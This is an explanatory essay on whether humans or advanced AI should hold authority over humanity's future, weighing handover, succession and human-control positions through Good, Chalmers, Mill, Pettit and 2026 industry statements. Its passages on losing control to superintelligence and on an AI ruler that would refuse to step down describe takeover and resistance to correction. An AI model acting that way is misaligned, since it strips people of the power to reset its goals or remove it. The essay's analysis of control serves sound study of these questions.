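# Who should decide humanity's future if advanced AI exists: human-centred and machine-centred views

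## The question and the main answers to it

Political philosophers and AI ethicists debate who should decide humanity's future once machines can reason better than people. The decisions include what humanity aims for, how it governs itself and which worlds it lives on. Human-centred views hold that people should keep final authority over these decisions, whatever machines can do. Machine-centred views hold that advanced AI should have that authority, either because it would use it for people's benefit or because it has a claim to the future in its own right. Parts of the argument are more than sixty years old, but for most of that time only specialists discussed it.

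### Superintelligence, self-improvement and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Such a machine could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

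Later writers have set different standards. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), asks for something at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion, give two standards: a machine that surpasses the brightest individual minds in every field, and one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters because humanity runs itself through parliaments, markets, laboratories and courts, rather than through its cleverest member. A machine could beat any one person at any task and still know less than all of those institutions together. Anyone who argues that AI should decide because it decides better than humanity needs the higher standard, or something near it.

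All these definitions are based on performance. For his argument, Chalmers defines intelligence by what a system does, whether or not it is conscious. A machine could therefore be superintelligent without being conscious.

Good expected such a machine to change everything because designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a route to it. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much money to build one with that of a baby, and a little more to build one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it works,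 and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed this would happen in 1978, and by 1965 he had moved the date to 2000. Chalmers was more careful and wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though it may arrive sooner than he expected.

Chalmers also set out the reasoning in premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after that, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, superintelligence. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor does the same. In calendar time, the generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but it may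 still allow large gains in speed and intelligence.

The assumption that each generation "manages the same" proportional gain is shakier. Suppose instead that each gain is half the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Even after infinitely many generations, the total improvement would be about 21%, which is too small to call an explosion. Good's reasoning gives grounds to expect that a better designer can improve on itself, but it doesn't establish how large the later improvements would be.

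A second qualification bears directly on who decides. Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Because disinclination and prevention are choices, a reader can accept the whole argument and still think that people are free to stop developing AI.

Good's most famous sentence describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers's quotation ends there, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper show in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* that the original continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

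Much of what Good meant by "docile" is now called alignment. An AI is aligned when its aims and conduct match what the people it serves intend or value. This definition is loose, because people can intend things that conflict with their values, as when a man who values his sobriety orders a fifth drink, and because "the people it serves" could mean one company's managers or the whole species. It does not require the machine to feel anything. Good observed in 1962 that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and such behaviour is enough for a machine to have aims in the relevant sense.

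Alignment also differs from control. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asks for systems that are both "aligned with human intent" and "subject to human control". It needs both requirements because a machine might pursue exactly what people value and still refuse to let anyone switch it off, as a devoted parent might overrule a child.

### Who decides, whose interests count, who continues to exist

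Writers on AI often switch between these three questions without saying so, sometimes within a paragraph, but answering one does not answer the other two.

Who decides is a question about authority, the right to make decisions that bind others. Authority is different from skill at deciding. The economists in a finance ministry may understand the budget far better than parliament does, but parliament still passes it. In Good's 1962 essay, machines make political and economic suggestions, robots take orders from people, and eventually a single "oracle" works under the control of the United Nations, so people formally hold the authority. A few lines later, though, an American and a Russian machine meet at a summit and "presumably decide" to merge, which Good offers as a possible route to world government. Good also thought that machines might feel pleasure and pain. If they did, the United Nations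 would be giving orders to something that can suffer, and its right to give them would not show that the suffering is unimportant. Authority also does not ensure survival. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If he was right, a government with undisputed authority could ban the machine and doom its own citizens.

Whose interests count is a question about moral standing, which a being has when its interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby has moral standing but decides nothing. Her parents decide for her, and they are supposed to do it for her good. An AI could likewise make humanity's decisions while the interests that counted were still human ones. Someone who became convinced that AI systems are conscious would have a reason to treat them well, but would need a further argument for letting them rule. Moral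 standing also does not protect a people from extinction, since the last members of a dying people have as much of it as anyone else.

Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought concerned with survival, which expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then face extinction or "permanent disempowerment". They reasonably group both outcomes under one doctrine, since both come from the same loss of control, but the two would be very different for the people affected. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors", a phrase that The Straits Times repeated in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A pet Labrador is well fed and its owner cares about its interests, but it has no say in where the family lives.

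Some people in the AI industry take this reasoning seriously. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he accepted the loss of human authority because he thought it much better than the outcome he feared most, in which everybody dies.

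### Four positions

Most of the views people actually hold fall under one of four headings, which differ in how they answer the three questions.

| Position | Who decides | Whose interests count | Who continues to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authority, with AI as an instrument | People; AI advises and carries out tasks | People's, and possibly AI's too | Humanity, with superintelligence in its service |
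| Human authority, secured by not building superintelligence | People, with no abler rival | People's, and possibly those of weaker AI | Humanity, without superintelligence |
| Handover | An AI whose purpose is to serve people | People's above all | Humanity, in the AI's care |
| Succession | AI | AI's in its own right, beside people's or ahead of them | AI; humanity perhaps not |

People can treat AI as an instrument and still delegate many tasks and decisions to it, as long as they keep the power to set the purpose of each one and to take it back. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, has a programme of this kind. Its goal is "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that works in the service of people, according to *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* in Outlook Business.

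Those who would rather not build superintelligence also want people in charge, but they doubt that Suleyman's approach would achieve this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the only plan he knows of that avoids handover, and that is not at least as doomed, is not to build superintelligent AI. The two human-centred camps disagree largely about whether people can stay in charge of something far more capable than they are.

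Handover and succession both put a machine in charge, but for different purposes. In a handover, people deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to an AI whose job is to serve them, and the transfer would no longer be justified if the AI served them badly. In succession, AI replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilisation, an outcome that its defenders find acceptable or good. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the writer Daniel Faggella have each argued for a version of this view. A decline in human welfare would not by itself refute the case for succession, but its defenders do have to show that the successor is worth having. Superintelligence in Chalmers's sense does not guarantee that, because it includes machines with no conscious experience.

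The table sorts views about what should happen, which can differ from what people expect to happen. Teslo's acquaintance, for example, expected a handover without wanting one. The same person can also give different answers for different periods. They could want humans to keep authority until someone can verify that an AI is aligned, and favour a handover after that.

### The state of the question in December 2026

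For most of its history the question was hypothetical, but it has become less so. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Landymore writes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that the result threw the mathematical world into disarray.

AI systems also help build their successors. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed before its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each new Claude speeds up the development of the next. This is part of Good's loop, which is complete only when machines also choose what to build. The share of code Claude contributes is little evidence of who makes that choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that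 the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely on its own.

The public argument was already under way when the proof appeared. In late October 2026 Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" of his industry, the belief that AI is bound to take over from people in steering society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry do not agree that this is good but share "the intuition that it is inevitable". OpenAI later published a version of the lecture on its website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

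A lecture cannot establish how common the belief is. Teslo, writing three weeks after she moved to San Francisco, had the somewhat different impression that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Both accounts come from people close to the industry, and neither is a survey. They also describe different attitudes, resignation and approval, which call for different replies. Chalmers's point about defeaters is a reply to people who think superintelligence cannot be stopped, but it doesn't address those who want it to govern.

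The debate soon moved into company statements and the general press. On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that AI executives were quarrelling over handover (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. The next day, Will Marshall warned in a TIME opinion piece, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

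## What it means for humans, not machines, to decide

People might not notice if a key decision passed from humans to machines, although Marshall's warning that this could happen assumes they would. A decision has several parts, and different parties can control them. Suppose a town council sets a goal of halving road deaths in ten years. Its engineers compare lower speed limits with new crossings and choose the crossings, and a contractor builds them. Two years later the council looks at the accident figures and orders half of the crossings removed.

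The council set a goal and revoked part of the result, while engineers chose among the options and carried out the choice. Most observers would still say that the council decided, because the engineers worked toward its goal and it could overrule them. The council delegated the rest, and the same would be true if an AI had done the engineers' work on the same terms.

But goals leave some questions open. A target for road deaths doesn't specify how much longer journeys may take, or how many parking spaces the shops may lose. The engineers settle those questions when they choose the crossings, so they set part of the goal too. The vaguer the goal, the more of it they set. If the council had told them only to make the town better, it would have kept little control beyond the power to revoke their authority.

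Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to the SSRC's summary of the book, deciding is computation, which people can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgment, which can take account of things that do not reduce to numbers, such as emotions. His "deciding" is therefore narrower than the everyday word. A tax office that calculates what a citizen owes is deciding in his sense, while a parliament that settles who ought to pay more is choosing.

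Weizenbaum concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes him as granting that computers can make judicial decisions but adding that they "ought not be given such tasks". His argument depends on the word "always", so it gives anyone who believes an AI could become wise no reason to bar it from serving as a judge. The distinction between calculation and judgment is easier to defend, and it applies to people too. A clerk who scores asylum claims with a points table is calculating, so having a human in the job does not guarantee that anybody exercises judgment.

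### Two accounts of control

People who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway, and a man whose plan is to win the lottery does not control his finances. When someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, the person sets the goal and the heating system gets it.

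Besides a goal, control in this sense requires someone or something to keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to handle the disturbances it will meet. For example, a heater that copes with a normal winter may fail in a blizzard. The system's parts must also work towards the same goal, as a delivery company's drivers must for the parcels to arrive. Finally, whoever sets the goals must be able to change them. In Chin and colleagues' example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by taking another road or a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original route.

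On this account, people need control over their own affairs, and control over AI matters only as far as it helps with that. People could run their own affairs without directly controlling the AI. They could also lose control of their affairs without any AI gaining it, for instance if a faulty system disabled the trains and communications that a government needs to meet.

Control also comes in levels. Chin and colleagues place everyday operational goals at the bottom, followed by tactical goals, strategic goals and finally ideals. People under a kindly AI ruler might set and achieve any number of operational goals, such as what to eat and where to go on holiday, without a part in the strategic ones. The dispute over humanity's future is about the upper levels.

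Humanity as a whole is an odd case, they acknowledge, because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, through culture, markets and competition between ideas. Control at this scale means the collective ability to set and revise the goals that determine humanity's future. They point to the United Nations development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on climate as cases in which something like humanity set a goal. Their example of a complete control loop is the response to ozone depletion. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

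Humanity could lose its capacity to set goals through persuasion as well as force. Chin and colleagues worry that an ideology in favour of letting AI succeed humanity might lead people to stop setting goals altogether. They also describe a slower route, in which many small delegations to AI, each sensible on its own, add up to the same loss. They advise changing humanity's goals gradually, with time to check that the new ones do people good, and suggest that the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage. That slowness is less of an advantage if machines change the world faster than the institutions can respond.

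Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, so mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering truths even though nobody set that goal. A deeper difficulty is that if humanity drifted into a future hardly anyone wanted, an observer could use the same method to conclude that this had been its goal all along. The ozone agreement is a clearer case of humans deciding, because particular governments agreed to it and could have refused.

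An older account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single mind to people acting through machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

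They call one of these conditions tracking. A system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, however many layers of software lie between the person and the outcome. A system that produces good results still fails this condition if its output would not have changed in the right way had the facts or reasons been different. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

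The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, then nobody meets the condition and there is a "responsibility gap".

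A system can pass both tests and still do terrible things. If a commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is guilty.

Chin and colleagues ask whether people can get what they set out to get, and would count a company or even an AI as being in control if it could. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the machine responds to human reasons (tracking) and whether a human answers for it (tracing). The difference matters most when people want to revoke a machine's power. An AI that governed a country could respond faithfully to people's moral reasons and have designers who understood it and accepted responsibility for it. It would seem to satisfy tracking and tracing even if it would refuse to step down.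 For Chin and colleagues, citizens who could no longer reset its goals would have lost control at that level. So tracking and tracing, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer only as necessary conditions, are not enough to ensure that humans decide.

### Governing society and completing a task

In a post on 25 November 2026, Amodei responded to an Axios report about attitudes inside Anthropic. He complained that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and described his view of automating tasks as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

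His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes him as writing that more automation of such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. His objection to AI governance doesn't depend on AI governing badly. He compared it to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

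A self-driving car is fairly clearly on the task side. The passenger chooses the destination, the public authorities make the traffic rules, and the car picks its lane and speed. The passenger can tell it to stop, and the authorities can take its model off the road. But if a hundred thousand cars share one routing program, and it sends them down the same quiet streets at eight every morning, the program is setting the town's traffic policy.

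An AI that designs a drug may make a far more difficult choice than the car does, but people check the result slowly and thoroughly. Somebody chose the disease, regulators demand trials, and a patient can decline the treatment. Human control is weaker earlier, when the AI selects which molecules to show people. Suppose one molecule shrinks more tumours and another does less damage to the nerves. If the AI discards one before anyone looks, it makes a trade-off that doctors and patients could have weighed themselves.

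Setting interest rates also looks like a task, since the output is a single number. Elected governments already delegate it to central bankers, often with an inflation target of about 2%. Suppose inflation is 6%. An AI might bring it down to 2% within a year but cause high unemployment, or take three years and put fewer people out of work. Unless someone has specified how to trade unemployment against inflation, the target does not determine which path to take, and whoever chooses is deciding how much hardship to impose and on whom. An AI that made this choice would be governing as well as completing a task from start to finish. A legislature could bring the arrangement closer to delegation by setting the trade-off itself and keeping the power to change it.

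If an AI drafts a country's laws, parliament keeps all the formal authority, because a draft binds nobody until members vote for it. Government lawyers draft most bills today, and few people think they rule the country. But a long bill contains hundreds of definitions and exemptions, and members who rely on a summary, perhaps written by the same AI, will approve many choices they don't know about. Official titles can also overstate a machine's power, because people may still be making the decisions. Albania appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, which Chin and colleagues describe as AI taking over decision-making "at least on paper".

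Amodei's distinction is useful for clear cases, but the difference is a matter of degree. Work becomes more like governing as people leave more of its goal undecided and as its results bind more people who had no say.

Amodei has described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely replies that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build such a thing at all, and that no one voted for it. The spreadsheet's makers did not set out to replace human labour in general, which weakens the possible objection that nobody voted for the spreadsheet either and that free societies let companies invent things without asking permission.

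Amodei concedes part of the objection. He accepts that some deployments may have to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing jobs. He also opposes letting AI build its successors unsupervised, because their abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to. One of his examples of a task was writing software from start to finish, but by his reasoning, that task is a matter for society when the software is a more powerful AI.

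### Two thousand approvals a day

Suppose an official in a benefits office must approve 2,000 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day. She formally makes all 2,000 decisions, but she has only 14.4 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks.

If reading a file properly takes five minutes, she could read 96 in a day, which is less than 5% of the total. If the machine gets one recommendation in a hundred wrong, the day's files would contain 20 mistakes, and 96 files picked at random would include about one of them. The other 19 would go out with her approval. She could skim every file instead, but she would have 14 seconds for each, which is enough to catch only mistakes that are obvious at a glance.

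No payment goes out without her click, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that this is enough for control. They borrow an example from the weapons debate of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The better test is whether she would have answered differently if the file had been different. A record of 2,000 approvals cannot show this, because the machine might have been right every time. Her managers could find out by slipping in some files they know to be wrong and counting how many she stops. If she stops none, she is not deciding these cases in any sense that matters.

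More time would help her, but it would not be enough to ensure that she used her judgment. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler that it called a "tank", with a slogan that a generative AI tool had reportedly supplied. Many Koreans thought the promotion mocked the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, and that some signed off without opening the attachments. The slogan was added later, and nobody submitted it for approval.

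People other than the official still decide some things in the benefits office. They wrote the eligibility rules, chose the system and can switch it off, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can have control from a distance. The office might even gain control by taking the official off the queue. She could instead study 96 random files a day, with the power to halt the system if she found a pattern of mistakes. In a five-day week she would read 480 files and find about five mistakes, which might be enough to start seeing what they had in common. Although she would approve far fewer cases, her power to halt the system means her judgment could affect every case it handles.

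Cases like hers suggest four conditions for a real human decision: understanding, live alternatives, the power to refuse and the power to reverse.

A person can understand a decision without following every step of the machine's reasoning. A patient who agrees to surgery may know nothing about surgical technique, but she knows what the operation is for, what could go wrong and what will probably happen without it. If those facts changed, her answer might change too. The official in the benefits office lacks even this much understanding of most of her files. For choices about a whole society, it is harder to say how much understanding is enough, because nobody has experience of their results.

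Live alternatives are options that could really happen, and whoever lists them has much of the power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner for execution, and threatens to kill them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that even if Jim picks, responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. An AI that offers a cabinet three budgets has already ruled out all the others, so the ministers need to be able to ask for a fourth or get one from somewhere else.

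The power to refuse has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. An official who loses her bonus whenever she falls behind 2,000 decisions a day is formally allowed to say no, but she isn't free to do so in practice. An airline pilot has more freedom. Pilots are normally expected to defer to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and there are rules for when that is justified.

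Fischer and Ravizza's theory raises an objection here, since it does not require a responsible person to be able to bring about a different outcome. Suppose the official reads every file carefully and approves each one for good reasons, but her "reject" button is disconnected and she doesn't know it. She may well be responsible for her approvals. But authority requires real alternatives and the power to refuse, even if responsibility does not. The payments would have gone out whatever she thought, so the authority over them lies elsewhere.

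The power to reverse is different, because a single decision can be real without it. A judge who passes a death sentence has decided, even though nobody can undo the execution. People need the power to reverse so that they can go on deciding. If a nation voted unanimously and with full understanding to put an AI in charge for ever, the vote would be a human decision, but later generations would have no say in whether the arrangement continued. A country could also end up in this position without a vote. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI system to pursue certain goals and later wants different ones, but finds the system too expensive to replace or impossible to turn off.

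## The argument from self-determination

People who oppose rule by AI often think it would be wrong even if the AI ruled well. Their main argument starts from self-determination, the standing of a person or a people to direct their own life by their own judgement. Step by step, it goes:

1. People have a claim to direct their own lives and, together, their common affairs.
2. That claim does not lapse because someone or something else would choose better.
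3. An AI with final authority over humanity's direction would override the claim.
4. So AI should not hold that authority.

Premise 3 is only about final authority. Mowshowitz points out that people will let AI make some decisions, and gives the Claude session he had running as an example. He can stop the session, so it doesn't contradict his claim. The argument is about something closer to sovereignty, the word in the title of Marshall's TIME essay.

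The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a claim can hold and still be outweighed. A landowner keeps her claim to exclude strangers from her land during a flood, for example, but she may not turn away people who are drowning. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no competing consideration outweighs self-determination. Premise 1 also does not specify whether individuals, nations or the whole species hold the claim.

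### Mill on choosing a plan of life

The best-known defence of premise 1 is in the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill granted that someone who let others choose his plan of life might end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but said he would need no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, weigh things up, decide, and have the self-control to stick to his decision. Mill thought these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He wrote that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself.

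Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace the men and women of his day with these machines, even though he regarded those people as starved specimens of what human beings could become.

Mill's argument applies in much the same way whether the ruler is a person or a machine, because it depends on what happens to people who stop choosing, not on the ruler's motives. But an AI could limit its decisions to war, law and the settlement of other planets, and leave everyone free to choose a job, a religion and a spouse. This limits the argument, because the third chapter of *On Liberty* is mostly about personal choices of that kind.

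Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) is a better source on collective decisions. Mill imagines a good despot of superhuman mental activity "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people" and asks what sort of human beings could develop under him. He argues that few people will take the trouble to think about public questions when their thoughts can have no effect.

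That prediction might be wrong. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still study the game, so people will exercise their minds at things a machine does better. But a chess player's moves decide the game. A citizen who debated tax policy under an AI ruler would be more like a spectator whose suggested moves the player ignores. The AI could leave some real decisions to local councils to keep people in practice, and Mill's argument would then be a weaker objection to AI rule.

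### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at their own discretion. Suppose a slave has a master so kind that he lets her do whatever she likes. If freedom were only the absence of interference, she would be free while his mood lasted. By Pettit's definition she is not free, because her master has the power to interfere even if he never uses it. She needs his permission for everything she does, so she has reason to flatter him and to keep out of his way on bad days.

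In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything except eating macaroons, but the law and customs of the time would have let him forbid much more.

Pettit objects to the power a master holds, so his objection stands even if a machine has no interests of its own and therefore lacks many of the motives that make masters dangerous, such as greed and wounded pride. He does require the dominating party to be an agent, so a natural event such as a landslide can't dominate anyone. But in *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List count as an agent anything that forms aims and beliefs and acts on them, such as a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. An AI capable of governing would easily meet that definition.

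The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined this kind of rule in the Culture, a civilisation that AIs called Minds run very well for its human citizens. The humans can do nearly anything they like but have no real way to hold a Mind to account. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds conspires to bring about a war.

A harder case is an AI that could never turn against people because its makers had permanently fixed its aims. In 1997 Pettit held that power is not arbitrary if something forces its holder to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. An AI with fixed aims might pass that test. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), he was asking whether those people control the power. An AI whose aims nobody can change fails this test, because nobody controls it. The later test seems better. If a hypnotist made the master's kindness permanent, the slave would be safer, but she would still have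 no say in what he did with her.

Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, objects that Pettit's account treats people as dominated when they are not. He describes a gentle giant who is stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community and could easily rule it, but who dislikes the idea and leaves to live alone. It sounds odd to call his neighbours unfree. If they are unfree, people would lose some freedom as soon as anyone built an AI that was able to take over, even if it only ever gave advice. Someone who fully accepts Pettit's account therefore has a reason to prevent superintelligence altogether, while someone who agrees with Kramer can wait to see what the AI does.

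### Benevolent colonial rule

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", as long as it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and placed Indians below the level at which liberty applies. This is awkward for premise 2, because a superintelligence could use the same reasoning to place all humans below that level.

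Mill's own standard suggests a reply. He thought people qualified for liberty once free and equal discussion could improve them, and people who have passed that threshold do not drop below it when someone cleverer arrives. An 18-year-old keeps her claim to run her own life however many wiser adults live on her street. Joseph Raz and David Estlund disagree about whether better judgement can help to justify a right to rule, but a threshold at least explains why being less capable than someone else is different from being a child. The weakness of this reply is that someone has to judge who has passed the threshold, and that judge may be biased. Mill worked for the East India Company and misjudged the people it governed in India, in a way that served the company's interests.

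Much colonial rule was violent and extractive, and it failed even to keep people alive. The 1943 Bengal famine, under British rule, killed up to three million people. To see whether colonialism was also wrong apart from these harms, philosophers imagine a colonial government that builds clinics, taxes fairly and tortures nobody.

Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), argues that colonialism is wrong because colonisers create a political association with the people they rule and then deny them equal and reciprocal terms within it. On her account, this would be wrong even if nobody had a special right to the territory. Anna Stilz, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), starts from people's interest in living under institutions that reflect their own shared judgement. The Western Allies occupied part of Germany after 1945 and helped to rebuild it. If they had instead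 annexed it permanently and governed it well, Germans would, on Stilz's account, still have had a complaint, even with good courts and rising wages.

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, gave the newspaper he founded in 1948 a motto to the same effect: "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity."

Ypi's argument is the harder of the two to apply to a machine. Equal terms between Britain and India make sense because British people and Indians both had interests to balance. If an AI has no interests, it is hard to say what equal terms with it would be. A supporter of handover could add that under an AI all humans would be equally far from power, and none would rank above another. That would be true only if nobody had shaped the AI to suit themselves. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, takes up Amodei's image of a "country of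 geniuses in a data center" and asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself rules that country. If the company does, Ypi's objection applies almost unchanged, with shareholders in place of the colonial power.

Stilz's argument carries over more directly, because the interest it protects belongs to the people under the government. They could be as estranged from laws written by a machine as from laws made in London. But her account depends heavily on what the governed think, so a population that sincerely regarded an AI's laws as its own would have less of a complaint than one that merely obeyed them.

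### Amodei's comparison with autocracy

Amodei's November post is a short version of this argument. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he argued the case against autocratic rule applies equally to rule by AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...".

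Only part of the case against autocracy applies equally to AI. Much of the objection to autocrats is that they enrich their families, surround themselves with flatterers and start wars over who succeeds them. An AI with no interests of its own might do none of this. Unlike an autocrat, though, an AI might never die, and it might not depend on soldiers and tax collectors who could refuse to obey. The point about legitimacy applies fully to AI, because efficiency alone gives neither a king nor a machine the right to rule.

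Amodei commits himself to more by saying "security" than by saying "efficiency", and "security" is harder to reconcile with his earlier remarks. In a February 2026 interview quoted by The Straits Times, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that means worse decisions. The remarks are compatible if the first is about tasks such as driving and the second is about who governs. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Amodei's comparison with autocracy could be sound even if Williams is right about his views.

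*All Watched Over* also rejects a benevolent AI dictator, but for different reasons. It argues that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. It holds that a model's personality, however good, cannot replace the democratic process, and that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

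One version of the argument treats self-rule mainly as a safeguard. People should keep power so that they can correct a ruler who turns out to be mistaken or malicious. Mill's third chapter and Stilz's article treat self-rule as valuable in itself, so that people would lose something important even under a ruler who never made a mistake. In ordinary politics the two views usually both support self-rule, since no ruler has been that reliable. A superintelligent AI might be. Someone who valued self-rule only as a safeguard would then have no reason to keep it, and if the AI knew what she wanted better than she did, she would do best to defer to it.

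### Religious versions

Believers can also support premise 1 by saying that God gave people their authority. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, appealed to Genesis in an Axios interview in November 2026. According to Mills, he argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments issued in January 2025, presents human intelligence as a gift from God that people should use in caring for creation, and AI as a product of that intelligence. It holds that, of the two, only humans are moral agents who can answer for their decisions. It also warns against idolatry, arguing that people who look to AI for what they should seek from God would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own handiwork. Pope Francis had warned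 G7 leaders in June 2024 against taking away people's ability to decide about their own lives and "dooming them to depend on the choices of machines".

This argument doesn't depend on how well the machine would rule, so these writers can easily defend premise 2. It also makes human authority harder to give away. If people hold their authority in trust, they are like a steward who may hire help but may not sign over the estate. The argument is limited because someone who doesn't believe in the giver has no reason to accept the terms of the gift, and a government whose citizens hold many faiths cannot base its laws on those terms.

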